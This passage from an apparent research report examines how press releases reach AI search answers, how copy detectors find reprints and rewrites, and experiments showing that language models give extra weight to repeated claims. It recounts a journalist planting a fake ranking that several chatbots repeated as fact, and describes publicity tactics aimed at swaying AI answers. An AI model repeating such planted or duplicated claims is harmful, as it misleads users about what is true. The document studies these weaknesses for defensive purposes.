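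| Muck Rack, 2025 | Over 1 million links, July to December 2025 | Releases on any site | 1.2% of links, rising to about 6% |
| | | Pages on three distributors' sites | 0.2%, rising to 1% |
| Muck Rack, 2026 | Over 25 million links | Press releases | 1.1% of links |
| Meltwater | About 8 million citations, May 2026 | Press releases | 0.3% of citations |
| Notified | Over 8,000 releases from one week in May 2026 | Releases that ChatGPT or Claude cited | 99.3% of releases |
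| Everything-PR | 250 releases from early 2026 | Releases that five AI tools cited within 90 days, directly or through news coverage | 19% of releases |

### Why the counts disagree

Notified's 99.3 percent is a share of releases, while BuzzStream's figures are shares of citations. If 7,944 of 8,000 releases each received one citation, those citations would make up only 0.2 percent of a pool of 4 million. Both results could therefore be accurate, but only BuzzStream's indicates how often a user is likely to see a release cited.

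Notified's announcement also doesn't specify whether it counted a citation as a link in an AI answer or as a fetch of a page. Its data came from its partner Profound, which sells tools for tracking AI answers. One of them records visits to a website by AI companies' software, and Profound's guide to it lists "citation visits" as a separate category. Nick Lafferty, explaining tools of this type, defines such a visit as a live fetch that a user triggers. A model can fetch a page and leave it out of the answer, so if Notified counted fetches, its 99.3 percent figure measures retrieval.

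The announcement also says most citations came within 24 hours. Eight days earlier, Notified's chief executive had put that share at 17 percent in a blog post about the same study (Carlson, 2026, *AI Visibility Now Forms in Hours, Not Days*).

Everything-PR also counted releases, but found a far lower rate than Notified did. It tested 250 releases, fifty of each of five types, and AI tools cited 19 percent of them. They cited 40 percent of the releases about mergers and acquisitions, 14 percent of those about product launches, and none of those about partnerships or awards. Even the overall figure is generous, because Everything-PR counted a release as cited if an AI tool linked to a news article about it. Across the five tools, 112 of 121 citations went to news coverage and only nine to a distributor's page. Everything-PR describes the other 203 releases as "never retrieved", but its method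 could show only that no tool had cited them.

Muck Rack's figures depend heavily on which press releases are counted. In its 2025 summary, press releases account for 1 percent of citations, but that figure covers only three distributors' sites. Counting releases on any site raises it to about 6 percent. PR Daily doesn't say which count the later figure of 1.1 percent uses, so the share could have fallen sharply or barely changed. The results also depend on the prompts. Muck Rack found releases almost exclusively in answers about industry trends, so a study that asked mainly about products such as headphones would find few.

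Muck Rack's 84 percent for "earned media" is much higher than the share for journalism, 27 percent, because it also covers government sites, encyclopedias, academic research and the websites of companies that the question didn't target. Those companies may have interests of their own. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that only 2.9 percent of citations went to the website of the brand it was tracking, but 75.2 percent went to other companies in the same field, including competitors.

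Distributors also quote research that is unfavorable to them. ACCESS Newswire's *Press Release Distribution Has Entered the AI Era* (2026) cites BuzzStream's finding that original editorial content received 81 percent of news citations. BuzzStream compared news articles with affiliate content, such as product reviews that earn a commission on sales. The figure does not measure the value of distributing a release, which BuzzStream found to be very low.

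### What academic audits found

Academic researchers have less stake in the answer, but none of their audits counts press releases separately. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations from 24,069 conversations between real users and 12 models in the spring of 2025. News outlets received 9 percent of the citations, and unreliable outlets rarely appeared. Yang identified news by website address, so a press release on a newspaper's site would count as news. Users' preferences between two answers were not significantly linked to the quality of the news sources, which suggests that developers who train models on such preferences will have little incentive to choose better sources.

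Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected AI answers to 651 questions about American home internet every day for 90 days. In ChatGPT's answers, 64 percent of citations went to internet providers' own websites, compared with 17 percent in Gemini's. These sites include price lists and help pages as well as press releases. The study has some commercial ties, since its authors run the monitoring platform that collected the answers, and the questions were written for a provider. It also used small versions of the models through APIs, and these may behave differently from the apps.

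*AI-Optimised Reporting*, a study from the University of Applied Sciences in St. Pölten, Austria, classified more than 24,000 sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had used for questions about corporate reporting. It found that 85 percent were the companies' own material and 3 percent were media reports. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), however, found that AI search strongly favoured outside coverage over brands' own pages. A company's annual report is a sensible source for its revenue, but a much worse one for judging the quality of its products.

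### Retrieved, cited and believed

A press release can affect an answer at three points. The search tool may retrieve it, the answer may cite it, and the model may state its claim as fact or rely on that claim in a recommendation. Citation counts measure only the second.

When Chen and Koudas repeated their questions in a way that revealed ChatGPT's searches, they found that it retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three of them. An uncited press release could still influence the answer, though the researchers didn't test this.

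A model can cite a page without using it. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen and found that nearly 40 percent of the cited pages contributed nothing to the text of the answer. The researchers work for a company in the AI search business, though this finding doesn't obviously help its sales.

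Models also mention companies without any visible source. In Chen and Koudas's data, no cited page supported 46 percent of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user hadn't named. Zhen and colleagues found a similar lack of sources for about 13 percent of brand mentions. Some of these names probably came from training, which a press release could have influenced years earlier.

Chen and Koudas also gave ChatGPT's model product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it that the names carried no information. The same description reached the top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another. The model's existing associations with a brand name can therefore change a recommendation even when the product description is identical.

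Chatbots could rarely cite press releases and still often accept their claims. If a chatbot took Tarnbrook's battery claim from the trade magazine's article, BuzzStream's method would count the citation as editorial content. The claim would still be Tarnbrook's, but a link to the article would give the user less warning of that than a link to the release.

A rough calculation suggests that press releases could influence AI answers more through news articles than through direct citation. In BuzzStream's data, editorial articles received about 11 percent of all citations. If 19 percent of those articles came wholly or mainly from publicity, as in the Cardiff newspaper sample, they would account for about 2.2 percent of citations. That is nearly nine times as many as syndicated releases and distributors' sites received together. The Cardiff figure describes British newspapers in 2006, so this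 estimate indicates only the possible scale.

Repetition may also help a claim at this stage. Among brands that appeared in cited pages, the number of pages mentioning a brand was the best predictor of whether the chatbots studied by Zhen and colleagues would name it. This doesn't prove that repetition itself influenced the models, because good products also get mentioned more often. Laboratory experiments can test this more directly.

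### A planted claim about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC published a test by its journalist Thomas Germain, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain wrote a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, and put himself first. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not present it as fact.

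Germain needed no copies of his page, because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating technology journalists. A search on such an obscure question returns whatever somebody has planted. The same could happen with a new product if only its manufacturer has written about it. A model can detect this situation because one person wrote the page, ranked himself first and cited an event that appears nowhere else.

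The hot-dog ranking was a harmless stunt, but Germain also described commercial examples, such as Google's AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, which drew on sponsored articles and press releases from paid distribution services. A clinic that pays to call itself one of the best would do so whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio of its claim is close to 1.

### Publicity written for AI tools

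Publicists now write releases with AI search in mind. Everything-PR advises them to put a number in the first 100 words, phrase the headline as an answer to a likely question, name at least five people, companies or places, and write an opening paragraph that makes sense on its own. It also recommends using the same company description in every release "so the repetition itself becomes a signal". Tarnbrook's claim of "90 percent after 5,000 charges" would fit this advice well whether or not the test was sound.

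Distributors sell similar help. Notified's "AI Press Release Optimizer" suggests changes to drafts. Business Wire advertises "direct, immediate access" to its releases for ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools. An executive at PR Newswire's parent company promises clients "a fast track to influence how their messages are picked up" by language models. The Toronto Stock Exchange tells listed companies that models use their archived releases during training as well as when answering questions.

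Some of the advice probably doesn't work. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18 percent more citations than pages without one. But the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because popular websites use these blocks more often and get more citations for other reasons. Notified's claim that its optimiser brings 15 percent more citations has the same weakness, since companies that pay for it may differ from those that don't.

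Within the same website, pages whose best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely had about 15 percent more citations. A release headed "How long does a home battery last?" might therefore be cited more often than one headed "Tarnbrook announces new battery", even though the heading has no bearing on how long the battery lasts.

Companies also use language models to write press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* estimates the share of text in corporate releases that a model wrote or substantially changed. By September 2024 the share was 23.8 percent on Newswire and 16.5 percent on PR Newswire, and it had barely grown since the end of 2023. In United Nations releases it reached 13.7 percent.

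These are estimates for whole collections of text and can't identify which releases a model wrote. In tests on text from before ChatGPT, the method overestimated by two or three percentage points, so the true figures could be nearer 21 and 13 percent. But it also misses heavily edited machine-written text, and the data are more than two years old. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), a survey of nearly 1,000 communications professionals, counts people who use AI at all, so its headline figure can't be compared with a share of text.

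AI search tools also cite many machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited the sources these tools cite and found at least one page labelled as AI-generated on 28 percent of 6,258 websites. A company can use AI to produce a dozen differently worded versions of one claim for almost nothing, though machine writing doesn't make the claim false.

### What developers tell their models about sources

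AI developers have published some rules on how their models should treat sources. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, say that models should weigh views by the evidence and favour those that reliable sources support. They also say that instructions in web pages and other retrieved material have no authority by default. This should stop ChatGPT from obeying an instruction in a press release to recommend Tarnbrook, but if the release merely says the battery is excellent, the model still has to decide whether to believe it.

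Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out Claude's intended character and conduct, likewise tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information. Claude should also use judgement about such material, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool but being sceptical of unreliable websites. A company's official website may be reliable about prices and opening hours but still exaggerate the company's achievements.

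System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can be more specific. In July 2025 xAI published a system prompt instructing its Grok 4 model to find sources representing all parties when a question involved statistics or subjective claims. Instructions for Claude's search tool leaked in May 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison discussed them on his blog. They directed Claude to prefer original sources, such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, to aggregators.

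Preferring original sources is good advice for tracing a claim. If a model had gone from the Litecoin news stories to Walmart's press site on the morning of the hoax, it would have found no announcement. Tarnbrook's website is the best place to check what the company promised, since a reprint may be outdated or a journalist may have changed the figure. But the website is weak evidence that the promise is true, and ranking it alongside a peer-reviewed paper obscures the difference between showing what a company said and showing that it is true.

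The categories researchers use to grade sources don't resolve this difficulty. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, sorts cited sources into six types, including "primary" and "commercial content", and a press release could reasonably be either. It is a primary source for the fact that Tarnbrook announced a result, but commercial content for someone deciding whether to buy the battery. Wikipedia handles this by letting editors cite a company for ordinary facts about itself but not for self-serving claims.

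A model instructed to prefer original sources could ask what each source is original for. Tarnbrook's release is the original source for the announcement, and the laboratory's records are the original source for the measurements. The performance of customers' batteries will show whether the claim is true. If the search finds only the release and articles based on it, the model can cite the release and answer, "Tarnbrook says its own test found 90 percent capacity after 5,000 charges. I found no independent test."

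## Finding copies in 200,000 news articles

A model can report that it found no independent test of Tarnbrook's battery only if it can tell which articles are based on the company's release. Metales and colleagues ran a standard copy detector over a large sample of news. The detector found reprints reliably, but it would have missed the trade magazine's rewritten article.

### How the detector works

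The sample contained 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, dated 2017 to 2019 and taken from CC-News, a public archive of news pages. The detector takes the first 2,000 characters of each article and cuts them into shingles, which are overlapping runs of five words. The sentence "Tarnbrook's new battery keeps 90 percent of its capacity after 5,000 charges" has 12 words and eight shingles. The first is "Tarnbrook's new battery keeps 90" and the next is "new battery keeps 90 percent".

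The detector compares two texts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a reprint changes the last word of the sentence from "charges" to "cycles". Only the last shingle differs, so the two versions share seven shingles out of nine, and the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. Changing "keeps" to "retains" instead lowers the similarity more, because four shingles contain that word. The versions then share four shingles out of 12, for a similarity of 0.33. One word matters much less in a whole article. Changing one word in 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words, would leave the similarity at about 0.97.

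Metales and colleagues set the threshold for a near-copy at 0.6. Two texts of equal length reach it when they share three-quarters of their shingles.

Checking every pair in the sample would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the detector uses a shortcut called MinHash. A scrambling function gives each shingle a random-looking number, always the same for the same shingle, and the detector keeps only the lowest number in each article. Every shingle in a pair of articles is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two articles' lowest numbers match only if the shingle with that number appears in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. The detector repeats this with 64 functions and uses the share that match as its estimate. For a pair with a true similarity of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06.

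Another technique, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each article's 64 numbers into groups and compares two articles only if they match on every number in at least one group. With 16 groups of four, for example, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 would almost certainly qualify, while a pair with a similarity of 0.1 would qualify about one time in 600.

Finally, the detector joins matching pairs into chains. If article A matches B and B matches C, all three form one chain, even if A and C don't match each other. This rarely grouped unrelated articles together. In chains of three or more, 98 percent of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. But a chain doesn't show who copied whom. A single chain can include two articles that each follow the same press release and a third that copies one of them.

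### What the 18.9 percent includes

The detector linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9 percent of the sample, to a near-copy from another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 chains. Most chains covered only two outlets, but 165 covered more than ten.

The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the archive. If an article had one copy, there was a 28 percent chance that the sample included it, compared with an 81 percent chance of including at least one of five copies, so the detector missed many short chains. The choice of settings mattered less. Comparing full articles raised the share to 19.4 percent, and moving the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 gave 19.9 or 17.4 percent.

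The full results for the 150 labelled pairs show why the articles matched:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belonged to one owner and shared an article | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column, broadcast report or similar material | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
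| Detector error | 27 |

More pairs come from shared ownership and licensing combined than from agency copy. A model that looked only for a Reuters or AP credit would miss the larger group.

An AI assistant drafted the labels and could see the similarity scores, which might have biased it. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, including some that the detector hadn't linked, without seeing the drafts or scores. They agreed on the exact label for only 84 pairs, but on all 100 they agreed whether one article depended on the other or both on a common source.

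The researchers removed most of the errors by deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles. This left only three errors but also removed seven real matches. The share of linked articles stayed at 18.9 percent, so false matches don't seem to have inflated it.

The eight press-release pairs can't show how much news comes from press releases. If only one outlet in the sample used a release, there was no second article to match. Some of the agency stories may also have started as releases, as they often did in the Cardiff study, but each pair received only one label. The articles also predate ChatGPT, so the count doesn't show how many sites now reword releases by machine.

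### Where comparing words fails

Client newspapers often trim agency copy before they print it. Metales and colleagues imitated this by removing the place line, agency credit, first line and last 30 percent from each of 200 articles. The detector linked 92 percent of the edited articles to their originals.

The machine rewrites described earlier were based on the same articles. The language models phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced 200 rewrites, and the detector linked none of them.

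Journalists reworded agency copy long before language models did. In *METER*, Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002) collected 944 court and show-business stories from nine British newspapers, along with the Press Association's copy on the same events. Where the agency wrote that a drink-driver "ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler", a tabloid wrote that a drunk driver "ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". A manual classification found that 300 of the newspaper stories came wholly from the agency's copy, 438 partly and 206 not at all.

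Clough and colleagues measured containment, the share of a newspaper story's word runs (shingles) that also appear in the agency's text. Containment catches short extracts better than Jaccard similarity does. If a newspaper cuts a release of 400 shingles down to 100, containment is 1 but Jaccard similarity is only 0.25, well below the threshold that Metales and colleagues used.

Single words were a better guide than three-word sequences, because journalists usually varied the wording and independent reports of the same trial often shared quotations. The best combination of measures scored 0.66 at sorting stories into the three groups, compared with 0.33 for guessing, on a scale that balances missed cases against false alarms. Telling wholly derived stories from unrelated ones was much easier, with a score of 0.93. Stories that mixed agency copy with other material caused most of the difficulty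 and were also the most common.

Software can do better when it has the release itself. On churnalism.com, which the Media Standards Trust launched in 2011, users could paste in a press release, and the site compared it with more than three million news articles. According to Moore, it matched strings of 15 characters and flagged any article that was more than 20 percent similar. Unlike the CC-News detector, the site could catch a release that only one newspaper had used.

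But somebody had to find the release first, which Moore (2013) writes in *How to Detect Original Journalism vs. Churnalism from Press Releases* had always held the site back. An American version, built with the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government campaign group, ran in the reader's browser and searched collections of releases automatically. Sunlight Foundation's *Churnalism* (2013) shows it matching a BBC article about epilepsy and migraines to a release on EurekAlert, a site for research news. The foundation is no longer active, but a language model with a search tool could do the same by looking for a release on the company's website and comparing it with each article.

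Comparing sentences by meaning instead of wording can match sentences that weren't copied, because reporters who describe the same event often write sentences that mean the same thing. *Rewrite the News* converted sentences in seven languages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looked for close matches between same-day articles from the Slovenian agency STA and 15 foreign agencies. It found 8,432 matching pairs of sentences. In more than half of them, STA had written its article before it received the foreign one, so it can't have copied the sentence.

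Checking the order of publication is therefore useful. The study reports reuse in 52 percent of STA's articles, but only 387 of 1,037, or 37 percent, still had a match after the researchers removed the matches that the order of publication made impossible.

### Counting new names and numbers

Metales and colleagues tried another way to catch rewrites. A rewritten article usually keeps the original's names and figures, whereas a reporter who gathers information separately tends to come back with new ones. Their entity-novelty test extracts the people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and quotations from the first 2,500 characters of two similar reports. If E(o) is the set of items in the earlier report and E(r) the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is:

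N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

The numerator is the number of items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one. The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

Suppose Tarnbrook's release mentions Tarnbrook Cells, its chief executive Ruth Hale, Leeds, 90 percent and 5,000. Three later articles would score as follows:

| Later article | Items also in the release | New items | Novelty |
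|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rewrite | Tarnbrook Cells, Ruth Hale, 90 percent, 5,000 | Friday | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Journalist's rewrite with background on the battery market | Tarnbrook Cells, Ruth Hale, 90 percent, 5,000 | Germany, 2019, 40 percent, European Union | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Article with interviews | Tarnbrook Cells, 90 percent, 5,000 | Two installers, York, 31 batteries, 2023 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

The test correctly flags the machine rewrite and passes the article with interviews. But it also passes the journalist's rewrite, which contains no new evidence about the battery.

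To measure the test's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 shared a source. The test distinguished the independent reports from machine rewrites with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, depending on the model that wrote the rewrites. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen independent report scores higher for novelty than a randomly chosen rewrite. At the 0.4 threshold, the test flagged 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, 90 percent of Gemini's and 81 percent of Llama's, and wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent reports.

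A simpler measure that compares articles by their rarer words had the same AUC on phi4's rewrites. Names and numbers accounted for nearly all of the novelty test's success, and quotations added nothing.

Rewriters can make the test less reliable by inventing details. When the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations, the test caught 74 percent of the rewrites, down from 91 percent. In another experiment, phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times. The test missed 6 percent of the rewrites, and all the misses came from three of the articles, so some originals seem to be much easier to disguise than others.

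The test is much worse at catching journalists' own rewrites. It caught only 11 of the 63 articles that shared a source, or 17 percent. The typical novelty of those 63 articles was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 of independent reports. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30 percent of them, but would also wrongly flag five of the 100 independent reports.

Overlapping word runs worked better than names and numbers on these articles (AUC of 0.90 versus 0.61 to 0.63) because some journalists had kept long passages. But every pair had a Jaccard similarity below 0.2, so the original detector would have missed them all. A better detector might treat even a small overlap as a warning sign and use the novelty test to catch machine rewrites.

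A report with few new names can still contain very good evidence. Suppose a university laboratory repeats Tarnbrook's test and gets the same result. A short report might contain only the university's name, Tarnbrook Cells, 90 percent and 5,000. Its novelty would be 0.25, so the novelty test would discard it as a copy. The novelty test also can't distinguish a report that confirms a claim from one that denies it if both contain the same names.

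### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can also reveal copying, as when the Daily Express repeated the Press Association's wrong year. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares looking for them to how teachers catch pupils who copied answers in a multiple-choice quiz.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned the idea into a calculation. Let ε be the chance that a source working alone gets an entry wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of entries that a copier copies. If all the wrong answers are equally likely, two independent sources give the same correct answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probabilities are:

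same correct answer: c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

same wrong answer: cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

Suppose sources are wrong 20 percent of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and copiers copy 80 percent of their entries:

| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
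| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

If there is initially a 20 percent chance that one trade magazine copied another, five shared correct facts would raise it to only 38 percent. Four shared correct facts and one shared mistake would raise it to 95 percent.

To detect copying, Dong and colleagues' software needs an estimate of which answers are wrong, but that estimate depends on who copied whom. The software therefore starts by estimating the right answers, uses them to estimate who copied, gives less weight to copied entries, and repeats the process until the results settle.

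They tested this on listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 books, they compared the results with the names on the covers. The most common answer was right for 71 percent of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 percent, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89 percent.

The software also identified the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most. A vote among those ten was right only 58 percent of the time, further evidence that being widely copied is a poor sign of accuracy.

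This method can find even reworded copies. If a language model rewrites Tarnbrook's release but keeps a misspelt name or a wrong founding date, the mistake will still link the articles. It can also link two newspapers that each used the release without seeing the other's story.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection has little evidence to use if the original was accurate. It can also mistake a popular misconception for copying. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) still assumes that there are several wrong answers, all equally likely, but two reporters could easily independently give a company's old address. Dong and colleagues describe an extension that allows for common errors. News stories also usually contain fewer comparable facts than a bookshop's catalogue.

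The most important error in a release may not help the software find copies. If Tarnbrook's 90 percent figure is wrong but nobody has measured the battery independently, the software can't identify the figure as a mistake the articles share. It would have to rely on a minor error elsewhere in the release.

### Clues within a single article

Sometimes a model has only one article and no release to compare it with. Using 64,784 health news articles and 23,068 press releases, MacLaughlin and colleagues tested whether software could still identify which sentences came from a release. They used the releases to train the software, then tested it on new articles without them.

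For the final test, two journalism professors compared 50 articles with their releases and scored each sentence from 0, for new or unrelated material, to 3, for a near-exact copy. They gave two-thirds of the sentences a 0 and a tenth a 3. In one example that scored 2, the release said that taller people may be more likely to develop blood clots in their veins. The article condensed two of the release's sentences into one and added that the data came from Swedish national registries.

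The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the professors' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking of sentences. The model did better when it could use the surrounding sentences. Five people who tried part of the task reached correlations between 0.14 and 0.40. They looked for quotations and specific numbers, but knew that these could equally have come from an interview or the research paper.

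The model was good at spotting close paraphrases in articles that mixed copied and original material, but poor at telling a loose paraphrase from original writing. This may be partly because the researchers had labelled most of the training sentences automatically by their overlap in wording. They had also removed articles that copied a release heavily, so we can't tell from their figures how much health news comes from releases. Newer language models may do better, but a sentence that could have come from either a release or an interview will remain ambiguous.

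Attributions such as "the company said" are a more direct clue. If three differently worded articles all attribute the 90 percent figure to Tarnbrook, a model can treat them as one source for that figure. Checking attributions could catch many of the journalists' rewrites that the entity-novelty test missed. Because attributions apply to individual claims, the model could still count an installer's comments in one of those articles separately.

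Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested how well 13 models read attributions. Trained students had marked 645 attributed statements in 43 news stories, along with who or what each statement came from. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Found the attributed statements | Identified the type of source | Found why the source was in the story |
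|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 89 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 88 | 52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77 | 91 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 74 | 90 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 65 | 91 | 37 |

The models usually recognised quotation marks and phrases such as "according to", but had more trouble with indirect speech. Three missed the sentence "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests", which attributes a statement to an unnamed group without quoting it. Vincent and colleagues ran the models with their reasoning features off, and the newest models were from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

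The last column matters for judging a speaker's interest because it covers the reporter's explanation of how a source is connected to the story. If an article mentions in its ninth paragraph that Tarnbrook pays an enthusiastic installer, a model that finds the installer's quotation but misses the explanation would give the installer too much weight. A model also can't find an attribution that the writer left out, as happened in the trade magazine's original article.

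### Sources that coordinate without copying

Suppose Tarnbrook secretly pays two reviewers to praise its battery. Each photographs one in their own garage, interviews their own neighbours and reports 90 percent capacity. The reviews share no sentences and name different people, and neither reviewer has read the other's. Their agreement still adds little evidence, because Tarnbrook would have paid for the same verdict whatever the battery's condition.

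Metales and colleagues simulated this kind of collusion by inserting the same false claim into pairs of independently written articles. Their word-overlap and entity-novelty tests together linked 5 of 513 pairs. The tests also wrongly linked 12 of 1,038 pairs of independent reports containing true claims, so they could not tell coordinated sources from honest ones.

Shared mistakes can expose some groups that coordinate repeatedly. One of Dong and colleagues' simulations included an otherwise accurate group whose members copied 80 percent of their other entries. The group needed only four members to make the software accept one false answer, but more than 700 members to make it accept five false answers, because they then shared too many answers that nobody else gave.

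Tarnbrook's two reviewers agree on only one claim, so this method would have almost nothing to compare. A model would need evidence from outside the reviews, such as a payment disclosure or a company register showing that Tarnbrook owns both websites.

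## Do language models count copies as confirmation?

If nobody filters out the copies first, a language model has to decide how much weight to give them. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well models do this. In one, models chose between conflicting facts, and in the other they judged whether a single claim was true. Both found repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, even though no new source supports it. The strength of the bias and its triggers varied between models.

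### Choosing between two sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers gave each model two tables about an invented person, company, building or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as a birth date or a headquarters location, and the model had to pick the right version. Because the entities were invented, no model could know the answer from training, and the researchers made the two versions about equally plausible. They created 7,440 pairs and showed each in both orders, because models can favour an option based on its position.

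The sources were invented too. A table might come from a government agency such as a civil registry, a newspaper, a named person, or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. To measure how much these names mattered, the researchers calculated a source-preference score. If C is the prompt without sources and C′ is the same prompt with them, the score for the source behind answer A is:

source preference = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

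Suppose a model sees two tables that give different birth years for an architect, 1961 and 1967. When neither table has a source, the model gives 1961 a 55 percent chance of being right. When 1961 comes from a civil registry and 1967 from a social media user, the chance rises to 75 percent. The registry's score against the user is the difference, 20 percentage points, which removes any preference the model already had for 1961. The researchers averaged the scores over all the pairs.

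Overall, the 13 models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model preferred a table with a source to one without, and the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Most models favored one of the two tables even when they could decline to choose. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is a sensible reply to two equally plausible tables without sources. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent.

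Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to predict its choices. In 38 of 195 such comparisons, the model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when it had to choose between facts.

### Two speakers or two tables

Schuster and colleagues then gave social media, the weakest kind of source, an advantage. They paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting answer from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column shows how much each version changed the average score compared with the original test of one user against one agency.

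| Version | Users giving the answer | Tables giving the answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named over one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

In the first and third versions, every model came to prefer the social media answer. In the second, the models stayed with the government agency.

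The large shifts came whenever the table appeared twice. Printing it a second time moved the score by about 28 points with two users and 30 with one, while adding a second user moved it by only 4 to 6 points. If the models had been following the majority, the first two versions should have had about the same effect, because in both two users disagree with one agency. The third version should have had no effect, because it adds no speaker.

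A small shift for a second user can be reasonable, since two people finding the same answer separately is better evidence than one person finding it. That reason doesn't justify a shift in the third version. The models also mostly preferred an unsourced table that appeared twice to a sourced table that appeared once, so repetition could outweigh having a source.

The researchers also told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back towards the government agency's answer, and it helped more when one user's claim was repeated than when two separate users made the same claim. But in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Retraining one of the smaller models worked better.

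Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found a similar effect without repeating any text. They gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence for one answer, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. When all the words came from one source, splitting them raised the answer's probability, relative to its rival, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Search tools often cut long pages into passages, so a long press release might gain weight this way even if only one site carried it.

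### What a ranking by institution misses

It makes sense to trust a civil registry over a social media user about someone's birth date, because the registry keeps the records and has nothing to gain from a wrong date. But a government often has a stake in what it says. Suppose a health ministry announces that waiting times at a hospital have fallen, and a nurse there posts that managers have been taking patients off the list without treating them. A model that ranks governments above individuals would favor the ministry's claim, even though the ministry benefits from being believed and the nurse could lose their job.

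Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they recognise that institutions "can be captured and lobbied" and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Oppenheimer was only an individual, but he knew the subject, and Pravda had an obvious interest.

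The experiment did not include companies, so it doesn't show how much weight models give a company's claims about itself. It does suggest how a company could benefit from the ranking. If a newspaper's website carries Tarnbrook's battery release, a model might give the 90 percent figure the credibility of a newspaper. A customer who measured 60 percent at home and posted the result would count as a social media user. The newspaper's name doesn't show who tested the battery or what they had to gain, and the model needs both facts to judge the claim.

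### Four judges and a false birthplace

In the second experiment, Metales and colleagues tested LLM judges, language models that use the evidence in their prompt to decide whether a claim is true. A judge saw a numbered list of one-sentence news reports, each with the name of an invented outlet, and then had to answer "True" or "False" to a claim, such as that a person called Ta Tasken was born in Lima.

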